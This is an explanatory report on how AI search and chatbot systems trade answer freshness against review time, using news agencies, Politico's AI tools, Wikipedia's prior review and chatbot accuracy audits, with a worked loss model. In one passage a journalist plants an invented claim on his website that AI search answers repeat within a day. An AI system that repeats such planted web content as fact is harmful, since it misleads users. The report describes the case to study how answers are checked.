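# Freshness and Review Time in AI Systems That Use Live Data

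## How up-to-date answers and checking compete for time

AI systems that use live data answer questions or carry out tasks using material collected minutes or hours earlier. Examples include chatbots with web search, the written summaries above search results, and software agents that book tables or compare prices. People use these systems for news, prices and schedules because the material is new, but new material is also what the fewest people have had time to check. During a check, the operator must either withhold the material, which loses value as it ages, or let people use it and risk harm from any errors.

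Many people now get answers this way. Google's AI Mode, which gives written answers to searches, had more than a billion monthly users a year after its American launch (Mohan, 2026, *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.*). OpenAI says the number of ChatGPT questions that trigger a web search is about a fifth of Google's search volume (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). The company has not explained how it compared the two figures, but it says people increasingly use ChatGPT for fresh information (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*).

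### One page on its way to an answer

The BBC journalist Thomas Germain used a joke to test how claims on a web page reach AI answers. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, credited it to a contest in South Dakota, and put himself first. He recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours. The claim went through several steps between his website and those answers, and somebody could have added a check at each one.

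Checking can first delay information at publication. Germain was his own editor, so he didn't have to wait for anyone's review, and the wait on large posting sites is hardly longer. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 22 sites linked to sources that AI search systems cite. On 18 of them, review took minutes or caused no visible delay.

Then a crawler, a program that downloads web pages, has to find the page. Google's crawler follows links from pages it has already visited or works through lists that site owners submit, and an algorithm determines which sites it visits and how often. Google does not yet have the page's text, so it can only check the site. An operator can exclude a site or send the crawler more often to sites with a good record.

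The next step is indexing, in which Google's software analyses the text, groups near-identical pages, picks one to represent the group and may store it in the index, the database that later searches run against. Google does not promise to index any page, and it names low quality as a common reason for leaving one out. Indexing is the first step at which a check can look at the text itself, and it happens before anyone has asked a question. An hour-long check here delays the page by an hour for every user, but it only has to be done once.

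When a question arrives, the system retrieves documents to base its answer on. In its May guide to AI search features, Google (2026) describes how the model turns one question into several searches, so that a question about a weedy lawn also produces a search for the best herbicides. Google's ordinary ranking systems then pick pages from the index. Other companies also run programs that fetch a page when the user asks a question. Cloudflare's *Bot reference*, a directory of such programs, lists OpenAI's search crawler separately from its assistant's fetcher, and does the same for Anthropic, the maker of Claude. A direct fetch can bring in a page that was never indexed and so missed any checks made at indexing. Checks at retrieval, such as a list of trusted sites or a rule that two sources must agree, have to finish while the user waits.

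Questions about old, settled facts raise little conflict between freshness and checking, because a model may not need to search for the answers. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested a GPT model with search as an optional tool. On simple factual questions, the model ran no searches and got every answer right. On trending topics, it covered 51% of the relevant concepts, compared with 72% for a version that searched nearly every time.

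An AI system that fetches a page on demand may still get an outdated copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unguessable codes in test pages and asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of Grok) about them. They then changed the pages and asked again, logging every request that reached their own servers. All three companies answered one customer's question from a copy they had stored for another. OpenAI's tool began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. The researchers also asked for the values of public counters that rise every few seconds or minutes. Google's answers were almost always current, while OpenAI's typically ran about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. Readers can't tell from an answer how old its information is.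 As far as an outsider can tell, the delay comes from reusing stored copies, not from checking the answers.

The model writes its answer from the retrieved pages. A second program can compare the answer's sentences with the retrieved text, or the system can abstain by declining to answer or saying that the facts are not yet established. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* describes the summaries above its search results as designed to show information supported by top web results. Checking for agreement with sources is a weak test when there is only one source. The top result about a South Dakota hot dog contest for journalists was presumably Germain's own page, since hardly anyone else can have written about it.

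Finally, the user reads the answer or an agent acts on it. Google's examples of agent actions are booking a reservation and comparing products. An operator can correct a displayed answer, at least for later readers, but by then a booking has already gone through. It therefore makes sense to check just before the agent acts, for instance by asking the user to confirm.

Liu and colleagues published test articles and queried ten AI search platforms daily. The platforms that cited the articles began doing so between 24 hours and more than five days after publication, though in a separate trial one platform took no more than an hour. Several platforms kept citing the articles after the researchers deleted them.

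### Why nobody reads the answer first

An editor reviews a newspaper article once for all its readers, but reviewing an answer written on demand serves only one reader, who is waiting for it. Suppose that each of AI Mode's billion users asked one question a month and a reviewer spent one minute on each answer. At 160 working hours a month, this would take about 104,000 full-time reviewers, and every user would wait a minute plus any time in the queue.

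A check on one answer also would not carry over to the next person with the same question, because the answer would soon rest on different pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which followed ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days, found that the engines generate new searches for every answer. Within a two-week window, 63–67% of the variation in citations between pages of the same website was repeatable. Two weeks later the figure was 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity, and ten weeks later it was 14%, 29% and zero, respectively.

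Human reviewers therefore shift to checking what many answers share, especially their sources. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's Crawler Docs Now List OAI-AdsBot For ChatGPT Ads* describes a narrow version of this for advertising, in which an OpenAI bot visits only the pages advertisers submit and may check them against the company's ad policies. Shared copies of sources make answers stale, but they would help reviewers check sources because many answers use the same copy.

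*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an audit of six chatbots by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, traced over 70% of wrong answers about same-day news to the system either finding nothing sufficiently relevant or answering from a page on the same theme with different facts. When the system found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Approving pages one by one would miss many of these errors. For example, when asked for India's share of the world's merchant mariners, one chatbot answered 10%, based on an industry website that gave 10–12%, while the BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. A reviewer might well have approved the industry page. The error was using it for that question, which only a check at retrieval or later could have caught.

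Operators can also set rules for whole kinds of questions. For example, they might allow election results only from named agencies, or have the system decline to give a disaster's death toll during the first hours. They can also check a random sample of answers afterwards. This doesn't help people who have already read a wrong answer, but it lets operators estimate how often the system errs.

### Terms and positions

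Freshness means how recently the information in an answer or action was true and obtained, but researchers often measure something narrower. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) counts the days between the date on a page and the crawl, then averages 1/(1 + age) over the pages an engine cites. A page dated the day of the crawl scores 1, a day-old page 1/2 and a nine-day-old page 1/10. This score measures the age of the page but not the age of the stored copy, which Chen and colleagues timed, and it doesn't show whether an article from this morning repeats last year's figures.

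Most pages that AI systems cite are months old. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), the median cited page was 5.1 months old for Claude and 8.0 months old for ChatGPT. The conflict between freshness and checking concerns the newest pages, where outsiders have had the least time to find mistakes.

Review latency is the time from an item's arrival to the end of its check, including time in a queue. The item may be a page, a post, an answer or an instruction to an agent. Pre-release review means checking it before any user sees it or any system acts on it. Post-release review means checking it once it is visible, then correcting, labelling or removing it if it is wrong. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, make the same distinction for online communities and describe the drawbacks of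 each approach. Post-release review leaves damage visible, if only briefly. Pre-release review takes up moderators' time, and the wait for their work to appear may discourage contributors from contributing again. Many communities combine the two.

Four positions on the conflict recur across AI products, newsrooms, online platforms and markets:

- **Check first.** Nothing goes out until a reviewer has passed it.
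- **Release at once.** Everything goes out immediately, and reviewers correct the errors they find afterwards.
- **Wait a fixed time.** New material sits for a set period, a fixed hold, whether or not anyone checks it meanwhile.
- **Sort by risk.** Items get different amounts or kinds of checking according to how likely they are to be wrong or harmful, an arrangement known as tiered review.

### A simple model of the loss

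A short calculation shows what separates checking first from releasing at once. It is an illustration, and its round numbers describe no actual system.

Suppose a true item is worth *B* over its life if it is visible from the start, and a false item does harm *H* if nobody takes it down. A share *p* of items is false, and a share *f* of an item's views falls within the time it takes to review it.

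An operator who releases first loses nothing on the true items. The false ones do harm until the review ends, so the average loss per item is

*pHf*.

Here *f* is the exposure before correction, the share of an item's total views that occur before somebody corrects the error. An operator who checks first lets no false item through, but the true ones miss their early views, which costs

(1 − *p*)*Bf*.

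This is the holding cost, the loss that builds up while an item waits for review. Checking first wins when *pHf* is larger than (1 − *p*)*Bf*. The review time enters both sides only through *f*, which cancels, and what remains is

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

On average, showing an unchecked item to everyone is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. Early views are worth having if this value is positive and do more harm than good if it is negative. The length of the review cancels out because it changes how many early views there are, not whether they are worth having.

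Now for some numbers. Say a false item does twenty times as much harm as a true one does good (*H* = 20*B*), views halve every two hours, and a review takes four hours. Half of all views then come in the first two hours and another quarter in the next two, so *f* is 75%. The threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If 2% of items are false, releasing first costs 0.30*B* per item and checking first 0.735*B*. If 10% are false, releasing first costs 1.5*B* and checking first 0.675*B*. Other review times give other losses:

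| Review time | Views within it (*f*) | 2% false: release first | 2% false: check first | 10% false: release first | 10% false: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29% | 0.12*B* | 0.29*B* | 0.59*B* | 0.26*B* |
| 4 hours | 75% | 0.30*B* | 0.735*B* | 1.5*B* | 0.675*B* |
| 12 hours | 98% | 0.39*B* | 0.96*B* | 1.97*B* | 0.89*B* |

Faster review reduces every loss in the table but doesn't change which policy loses less in any row. That depends on the error rate and on how much harm a false item does compared with the good a true one does. If the harm and the good are equal, checking first is better only when more than half of all items are false. If the harm is a hundred times greater, the threshold falls to about 1%. At the same error rate, it could therefore be better to show football scores before checking them but to check evacuation orders first, which is the basic argument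 for sorting items by risk. A fixed hold without any checking does badly here because it loses early views and catches no errors. It can help only if errors come to light on their own during the wait.

The steady halving of views is plausible for time-sensitive material. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that, for questions where timeliness matters most, citations fall roughly exponentially with a page's age. But those ages run to weeks and months, so the finding doesn't support the two-hour figure.

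### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss some, those errors stay visible after the review whether it happens before or after release, so they add the same loss to both policies and don't affect the choice between them. This holds only if reviewers do equally well before and after release, and they may well do worse when a queue of users is waiting.

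The model's assumption that corrections stop all harm as soon as the review ends is more fragile. Chen and colleagues found that even after OpenAI's tool had fetched an updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated. Suppose that a fifth of the views after a correction still show the error. The expected harm from releasing first is then *pH*(*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*)), and *f* no longer cancels. The threshold falls from 4.8% to 4.5% with a four-hour review, and to 3.3% with a one-hour review. When corrections are incomplete, faster review therefore strengthens the case for checking first, because it reduces the loss from holding an item but doesn't prevent the harm from errors that remain after a correction.

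The case for releasing first also assumes that harm grows in proportion to views. This is true of a misleading headline, which does a little damage to each reader, but not of an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account, where a single use does all the damage. In that case, the expected harm from releasing first is the full *pH*, however fast the review is.

Finally, the operator has to know the error rate *p*, the benefit *B* and the harm *H*. In Stanford HAI's audit, the three best chatbots got between 4.4% and 6.3% of multiple-choice questions wrong, a range that spans the 4.8% threshold. An operator with similar rates could pick the wrong policy by misjudging *p* by one percentage point. The ratio of harm to benefit is even harder to estimate. If the illustration had used a ratio of 10 instead of 20, the threshold would have been 9.1%, and all three chatbots' error rates would have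 been below it.

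## Checking before release: news agencies, newsrooms and Wikipedia

Banks, traders and other newsrooms pay news agencies to be early, yet the agencies tell their journalists to check first. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells staff, "Accuracy always comes first. It's better to be late than wrong." In *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, Ramachandran, the agency's chief technology officer, likewise says of AI that "a fast wrong answer is worse than a slow right one."

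Agencies have more reason than most publishers to fear errors. The Associated Press (2024), or AP, says in its statement of news values that more than half the world's population sees its content on any given day. Other outlets republish much of what an agency sends, so a correction must reach each of them before it reaches their readers. Clients also save time by relying on the agency's check. A bank that had to confirm every alert itself would lose the seconds it had paid for. In the earlier model, the harm *H* from a false agency report is many times the benefit *B* of a true one, so checking first is better even if only a small share of unchecked items are false.

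### Publishing one line at a time

News agencies keep the check short by publishing very little at first. According to *The Drill for Breaking News*, a chapter of Reuters's handbook that a blogger reposted in 2019, the agency starts with an alert of up to 100 characters in capital letters, followed by a "newsbreak" or "urgent", then fuller updates, and finally a wrap-up. A hundred characters hold about 16 words, enough for one claim. If a chief executive resigns, the reporter has to confirm only the name, the company and the resignation before sending the alert. The reasons and the share price can wait for later versions. According to the French teaching site Éduscol, Agence France-Presse (AFP) also publishes once it has cross-checked the information, and chooses between a flash, an alert and a longer dispatch depending on importance.

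Alerts nearly always name their source, which also shortens the check. To report that a company says it will cut 500 jobs, a journalist has to confirm that the company said so, not that it will make the cuts. But an alert that quotes its source accurately can still mislead readers.

Agencies are stricter when the source is anonymous. At AP, the information must be vital and unavailable any other way, and the source must be reliable and in a position to know. The reporter's manager must know who the source is and approve the material. AP routinely requires more than one anonymous source and tells staff to hold the story while they look for others. It accepts a single source only in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that its accuracy is not in doubt. Reuters also publishes stories from a single anonymous source in exceptional cases, with special authorisation.

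AP's most damaging recent failure was an alert based on a single anonymous source. On 15 November 2022, the alert quoted a "senior U.S. intelligence official" as saying that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, a NATO member, and killed two people. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* describes the immediate fear of a clash between Russia and the United States. Two people had died, but not in a Russian strike. *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022) reports that AP retracted the story a day later, dismissed the reporter who had received the tip and began reviewing its rules on anonymous sources. The value of review before release depends on what evidence editors accept as sufficient, and the pressure to accept less is greatest on the biggest stories.

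Reuters lets its journalists report a rumour before they have confirmed or refuted it if the rumour is moving a market very fast and violently. This fits the model because traders are already acting on the claim, so reporting it as a rumour adds less harm than usual, and clients urgently need to know why prices are moving.

### Corrections have their own procedure

Agencies that check first still make mistakes, and they have formal notices for them. Reuters filed its corrections policy with the International Fact-Checking Network, which published it in IFCN's *Criteria 6.5*. The policy divides errors by how much they could mislead a reader:

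| Notice | When Reuters uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | A factual error changes the meaning or damages the story's credibility | "Billion" instead of "million" |
| Refile | A minor slip has no bearing on an investment decision | A misspelt common word |
| Withdrawal | The story is entirely wrong, or too flawed to correct | An alert about an announcement that never happened |

Each correction notice includes a line explaining the change. Reuters forbids staff from quietly correcting an error in the next update. It gives that update a new story number so that the corrected version stays on clients' screens. AP requires the word "correction" on the notice and bans softer terms such as "clarifies". It also asks subscribers who used an incorrect fact from a previous day to publish the correction.

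At Reuters, a reporter may write a correction, but a regional editing desk has to publish it, even if the reporter's bureau published the original directly. This extra check protects clients from a second mistake, but the first one stays uncorrected for longer. For market-moving data and company announcements, Reuters therefore lets the team that made the error send an interim warning immediately. The original stays up until the desk withdraws it.

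The policy's sample warning concerns an automated alert that a central bank had raised interest rates when the bank had made no announcement. Reuters evidently sends some alerts automatically and has prepared for false ones. It requires checks before publication for journalists' work and much of its AI output, but not for everything it publishes.

### What a journalist can check in six seconds

Reuters also uses AI to draft alerts from press releases. The agency's staff explain the process in a conversation reported in *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025). About 100,000 releases arrive each day, and software first discards those that contain no news. A tool called Fact Genie then scans each remaining document in under five seconds and suggests alerts. Jane Barrett, the agency's head of AI strategy, says in Reuters' *AI and the Future of News* that the tool also highlights the relevant passages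 so journalists can check the wording quickly. A journalist reviews and cross-checks each suggestion before deciding whether to send it.

Reuters aims to publish key alerts within 30 seconds of receiving a release. Chris Peters, its speed editor, says the first alert often goes out within six seconds. In *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, Bucy (2026) reports that some financial alerts take six to eight seconds and says journalists must verify AI-generated claims before publication. "AI is a tool, but the journalist is responsible," says Sabine Wollrab, a Reuters bureau chief, in WAN-IFRA's *From call centres to newsroom tools* (2025).

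If the scan takes almost five seconds and the alert goes out after six, the journalist has about one second to check it. People read around four words a second, so reading a full-length alert takes about four seconds. The fastest alerts must therefore be very short, or come from documents that Fact Genie scans in much less than five seconds, or from journalists who already know what they are looking for. The six-second figure is also hard to reconcile with the account of Sri Prasad, a product manager, who says the language model takes ten seconds to generate alerts. The two figures may refer to different releases or different versions of the tool.

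In a few seconds, a journalist can compare a number with the highlighted passage and check the company's name, the period, and whether the figure is in millions or billions. Reuters lists confusing millions with billions as a common error. The journalist has no time to read the rest of the document, where a one-off gain might explain a rise in profit, or to find out whether the company's statement is true. If the alert takes the full 30 seconds, the journalist has perhaps 25 seconds for checking, which is enough to read the surrounding paragraph.

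Company results suit such a brief check because the company is the authoritative source for what it has reported. Reuters even exempts routine results from its rule that every alert must name a source. Journalists know roughly when the results will come and which figures matter, and they can check each figure against the document. Bucy observes that traders quickly notice any error that gets through, whereas an error in political reporting may stay hidden for months.

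But the items that are easiest to check in six seconds are also the safest to automate. Peters says that machines can handle structured data such as earnings, while a chief executive's dismissal or a round of layoffs needs a person. Human review therefore adds most when the document is irregular, which is also when a careful check takes longest. Peters also says that simplifying a central bank statement quickly is risky, though he thinks Fact Genie does it better than any human. He gives no error rate for the alerts, with or without the tool. Better evidence on whether people catch errors at this speed comes from elsewhere.

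The journalist also sees only what the software lets through. If the filter discards a release that contains real news, the journalist has no suggestion to review. Prior review can stop false alerts, but it can catch missed news only if someone also samples the discarded releases.

Reuters has since extended the method beyond one-line alerts. Its editor-in-chief, Alessandra Galloni, said in March 2026 that Fact Genie was also producing some first "urgents" (reported in Roush, 2026). The agency can draft such a paragraph in under a minute, according to a newsroom account in Talking Biz News. Ramachandran says that journalists edit and verify the output of the summarising and translation tools before it reaches readers. He doesn't explicitly say the same of Super Summaries, an AI product that has added more than 3,600 companies to Reuters's earnings coverage, only that the agency applies editorial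 judgment to it.

A proper check can use up the time that AI saves. Reuters's parent company once built a tool to write synopses for its legal editors. Junior editors worked faster with it, but senior editors slowed down because they analysed the AI's choices and reread the original text. Bucy calls this extra work a "verification tax". It matters less when the original task is slow. At the BBC, rewriting a local story in house style takes about 30 minutes, and an AI tool now produces the first version. A journalist could spend ten minutes reviewing that version and still finish much sooner. The BBC requires a journalist to approve every AI-assisted story.

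### Politico's unedited summaries

Politico, an American political news company, tried publishing AI text without an editor reviewing it. During the 2024 Democratic National Convention and that year's vice-presidential debate, it ran AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. In March 2025 it launched Report-Builder, a tool it developed with the company Capitol AI. The tool generated policy reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to articles by Politico's journalists.

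The journalists' union had negotiated rules on AI in its first contract, which members ratified in 2024. Management had to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that would materially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. The union took the company to arbitration over both tools.

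*Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports errors that the union described at the time of the July 2025 hearing. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. Report-Builder treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. It also invented lobbying causes for groups that do not exist. The union said that Politico had quietly removed errors from the summaries without following its usual corrections procedure.

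The arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico's use of both tools had broken the contract because the company gave no notice, did not bargain and provided no human oversight. He also found that it had posted the live summaries outside its normal publishing system and had not corrected their errors. He wrote that "AI is the clear winner" if the goal is speed and accuracy is sacrificed, but that if accuracy and accountability are the minimum, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

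In a statement to staff, Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, defended the pace of change. They said that new AI products were already changing how people find news and that Google, Apple and Meta were competing for Politico's audience. "The media landscape is shifting as we speak, and we must adapt quickly," they wrote in the statement, which Ponsford (2025) printed in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*. They promised to respect the ruling and called the newsroom's journalists and editors the company's greatest advantage, but did not address the errors. In 2026, after months of negotiations, management agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*, an account by the union's parent organisation, CWA.

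The ruling is weaker evidence about accuracy than the union's account suggests. The arbitrator had to decide whether Politico had kept to its contract, and the published examples don't show how often the tools made mistakes. No one compared the tools' output with a version that an editor had checked.

The two tools would also have needed very different amounts of review. Everyone who visits the homepage sees the same live summary, so one editor could have read each summary during the debate with a short delay. Report-Builder generated reports for individual subscribers, so an editor would have had to review each one for a single customer. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, and verifying the claims takes much longer. Adding an editor would have been fairly cheap for the summaries but would have changed the Report-Builder product.

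### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

European law gives publishers another reason to have someone review AI text. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't have to if the text has undergone "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, so review alone is not enough. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

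The Act allows unreviewed text if it is labelled, so Politico could have published its live summaries without an editor if it had run them in the EU under this rule. An AI-drafted alert that a Reuters journalist approves would probably need no label. The article sets no minimum review time or standard of accuracy, so it is unclear whether a one-second glance would count. It is also unclear how far the rule covers chatbot answers, since a reply to one user may not count as "published" text.

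The exemption is valuable to publishers because labels can reduce readers' trust. Barrett cites research in which audiences said they were less likely to trust content labelled as AI-produced. A publisher can avoid the label by paying for a review, but it also has a motive to spend as little as possible on that review. The BBC voluntarily gives up this advantage. According to Bucy, it puts the label "How we used AI" at the top of content even though journalists have approved it.

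### Wikipedia's test of prior review

Unlike newsrooms, Wikipedia cannot pay its reviewers or choose its writers, and critics have long feared that reviewing edits before publication would drive volunteers away. Several language editions have tried it, using a system called FlaggedRevs. Edits by trusted users appear immediately. Edits by other users, usually people with new accounts or none, go into a queue, and readers see the last approved version of the article until a trusted volunteer approves the change. On the German Wikipedia, an editor becomes trusted automatically after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

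Tran and colleagues studied 17 of the 24 language editions that had adopted the system, leaving out those with too little activity or incomplete records. They compared the 12 months before each edition switched it on with the 12 months after. Using a statistical model, they estimated each edition's earlier trend, then tested for a sudden jump at the switch and a change in the trend afterwards. They expressed each change as a multiple of the edition's standard deviation, its typical month-to-month variation, so that the largest editions would not dominate. The study had no control group, but the editions adopted the system at different times, so an outside event is less likely to explain the results.

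The table gives the estimated immediate changes, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits visible to the public | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | about 0 | −0.32 |

The large fall in visible rejected edits shows that the system served its main purpose, but this result was partly guaranteed, because a queue that hides unapproved edits also hides those that reviewers later reject. The measure also counts every rejected edit as bad, so it doesn't show how often reviewers rejected good edits. Prior review did not clearly teach people to write better edits. The share of edits that volunteers rejected barely changed among newcomers, and the larger fall among all editors was not statistically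 significant.

The feared loss of contributors was small. Among almost two million newcomers, the system reduced the rate at which people returned for another editing session by about 2%. Edits by people without accounts fell by 0.63 standard deviations. The researchers say this result is not significant after correcting for multiple tests, but their reported p-value of 0.003 is below their corrected cut-off of 0.00625, so the decline is probably real. For contributors as a whole, they conclude that any effect was "moderate at most".

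This conclusion is more secure for immediate effects than for later ones. The monthly trend in all edits also turned down, by 0.064 standard deviations a month. Over a year, that would add up to about three-quarters of a standard deviation, more than any immediate change in the number of edits. The estimate was not statistically significant, so it may be noise, but the study can't rule out a slow decline.

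FlaggedRevs also held back only some edits. The study supports checking the work of unknown contributors first, but provides little evidence about what would happen if experienced editors also had to wait for review.

### When the queue grows

The waiting time depends heavily on the number of reviewers. When Tran and colleagues wrote in 2022, the German Wikipedia had 19,994 users with review rights, and the median wait for edits by people without accounts was two hours. The Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers, about an eighth as many, and a median wait of more than 13 days, over 150 times as long.

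The two editions differ in other ways, but queues alone can produce gaps this large, because a team that is keeping up comfortably can fall far behind after a small increase in work. Suppose a team can review 100 edits an hour, and that edits arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to check. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is 1/(*capacity* − *arrivals*), with both measured per hour. If 90 edits arrive each hour, the average is six minutes. If 99 arrive, it is an hour, and at 99.9 it is ten hours. If 101 arrive, there is no stable average, because the backlog grows by 24 edits a day for as long as the rate continues.

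FlaggedRevs could create a backlog on its first day because it sent reviewers untrusted users' past edits as well as new ones. Volunteers complained that its interface was not designed for checking every edit in real time, and some editions struggled to recruit enough reviewers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, stopped new deployments of FlaggedRevs in April 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time needed to set it up and maintain it.

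A long wait does less harm in an encyclopedia than it would in a news service. A correction to an article on medieval trade loses little value in two weeks, and readers have the older version in the meantime. When a head of government resigns, a trusted editor can update the article immediately, although the same edit from a newcomer has to wait. AI systems that answer from live data have no such trusted authors for most of what they write. If views of their answers halved every two hours, as in the earlier illustration, an answer would lose half its views during the wait on German Wikipedia and practically all of them during the wait on Russian Wikipedia.

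### The objection from volume

The main objection to checking answers before release is that there are too many of them. AI Mode alone would need about 104,000 full-time reviewers, according to the earlier estimate. Software could do some of the checking, but then most answers would lack the human judgment that the news agencies insist on.

Defenders of prior review can reply that it is affordable if publishers limit it to a few formats. Reuters publishes around 100,000 business alerts a month. If a journalist spent 25 seconds checking each one, the checking would take about 694 hours, the work of four to five full-time staff. Reuters actually has 250–300 journalists on this work. They also report, cover different markets and languages, and have to be at their desks when many companies publish results at once. The number is still only in the hundreds because each alert is short and goes to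 many clients.

The reply doesn't address what should happen to everything else. One answer is not to publish it. The NewsGuild wants journalists to have "the final say in published work", and Politico's agreement to end both tools has the same effect. This applies the principle of checking first consistently, but along with the errors, readers lose whatever was useful in the unreviewed material, such as coverage of small companies that no journalist has time to write about. The alternative is to publish the rest with lighter checks or none, as Wikipedia does with its trusted editors, but that is already a form of sorting by risk.

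An AI search company could reserve review before release for questions that many people ask and where errors could do serious harm, such as when polls close or which areas are under an evacuation order. Reviewers would approve one answer to each question, and the system would show it to everyone who asked. Suppose the company kept 500 such answers and a reviewer spent one minute on each every hour, day and night. This would take 200 hours of work a day, or about 38 full-time reviewers. Checking every ten minutes would take about 225 reviewers. The number of reviewers needed depends less on how many people ask than on how fresh the answers have to be.

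## Releasing at once: AI answers drawn from the live web

Unlike news agencies, chatbots with web search show an answer as soon as the model has written it. People check it later, if at all, as on X, where users attach Community Notes to posts that others have already read. AI companies have too few reviewers to check most answers before release, but there are also good reasons to release at once, starting with the harm that old information can do.

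### Outdated answers about voting

In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six AI models, with web search available, about voting in ten American states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) compared the answers with official sources. Of the answers in English, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the national rates are probably lower.

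One question was about what happens when officials cannot verify the signature on an Arizona voter's mail ballot. Voters used to have five business days after Election Day to fix the problem, but in 2026 they had five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, the old rule gives a deadline of 10 November, two days after the real one. Every model except Gemini gave the old rule, and a voter who relied on it could have lost their vote.

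A second test, closer to the election, covered seven AI products. Gardner (2026), whose nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test, reports the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

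Among other errors, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the website and found similar answers. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

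These results are a good reason to use current sources, but a weaker reason to skip checking them. Some of the errors had nothing to do with age, and most of the outdated rules were very old. Minnesota changed who may witness an absentee ballot in 2024, and models still gave the old rule two years later. A reviewer could have spent a week checking the new rule without affecting those answers. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact checkers Full Fact, describes a similar problem. Chatbots that were asked the same questions every day for ten weeks sometimes failed to recognise that a policy or figure had changed.

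### Why people might want an unchecked answer

The case for immediate release is stronger for same-day news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on the Stanford audit, reports that turning off live search lowered chatbots' accuracy on American and Canadian news by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would have scored 20%. A chatbot that had to wait a day for new pages would do somewhat better, because it would still have yesterday's, but it would miss much of what people were asking about.

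Many users also seem to know that chatbots make mistakes. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Stanford HAI reports that about half of adults who get news from chatbots say they have seen information they believed was wrong. They evidently find the answers useful enough to keep asking. But about a third say they struggle to tell what is true, and people can't discount errors they don't recognise. Recognising errors gets harder as chatbots improve, because users who have had many correct answers have little reason to doubt the next one.

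When a chatbot withholds a false answer, the user may look elsewhere and find the same falsehood. The earlier model ignores this possibility and assumes that withholding the answer prevents all its harm. If the chatbot's error rate is *p* and the error rate of the user's next source is *q*, refusing to answer makes the user better off only when *q* is smaller than *p*, and even then the user has spent extra time. Refusing to say when polls close is therefore sensible if the user then checks the election office's website, but not if the user turns to a rumour on social media.

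### How accurate the answers are on ordinary news

For 14 days in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues generated 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each of six regional BBC news services. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots, mostly within 24 hours of the news being published. The questions covered details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

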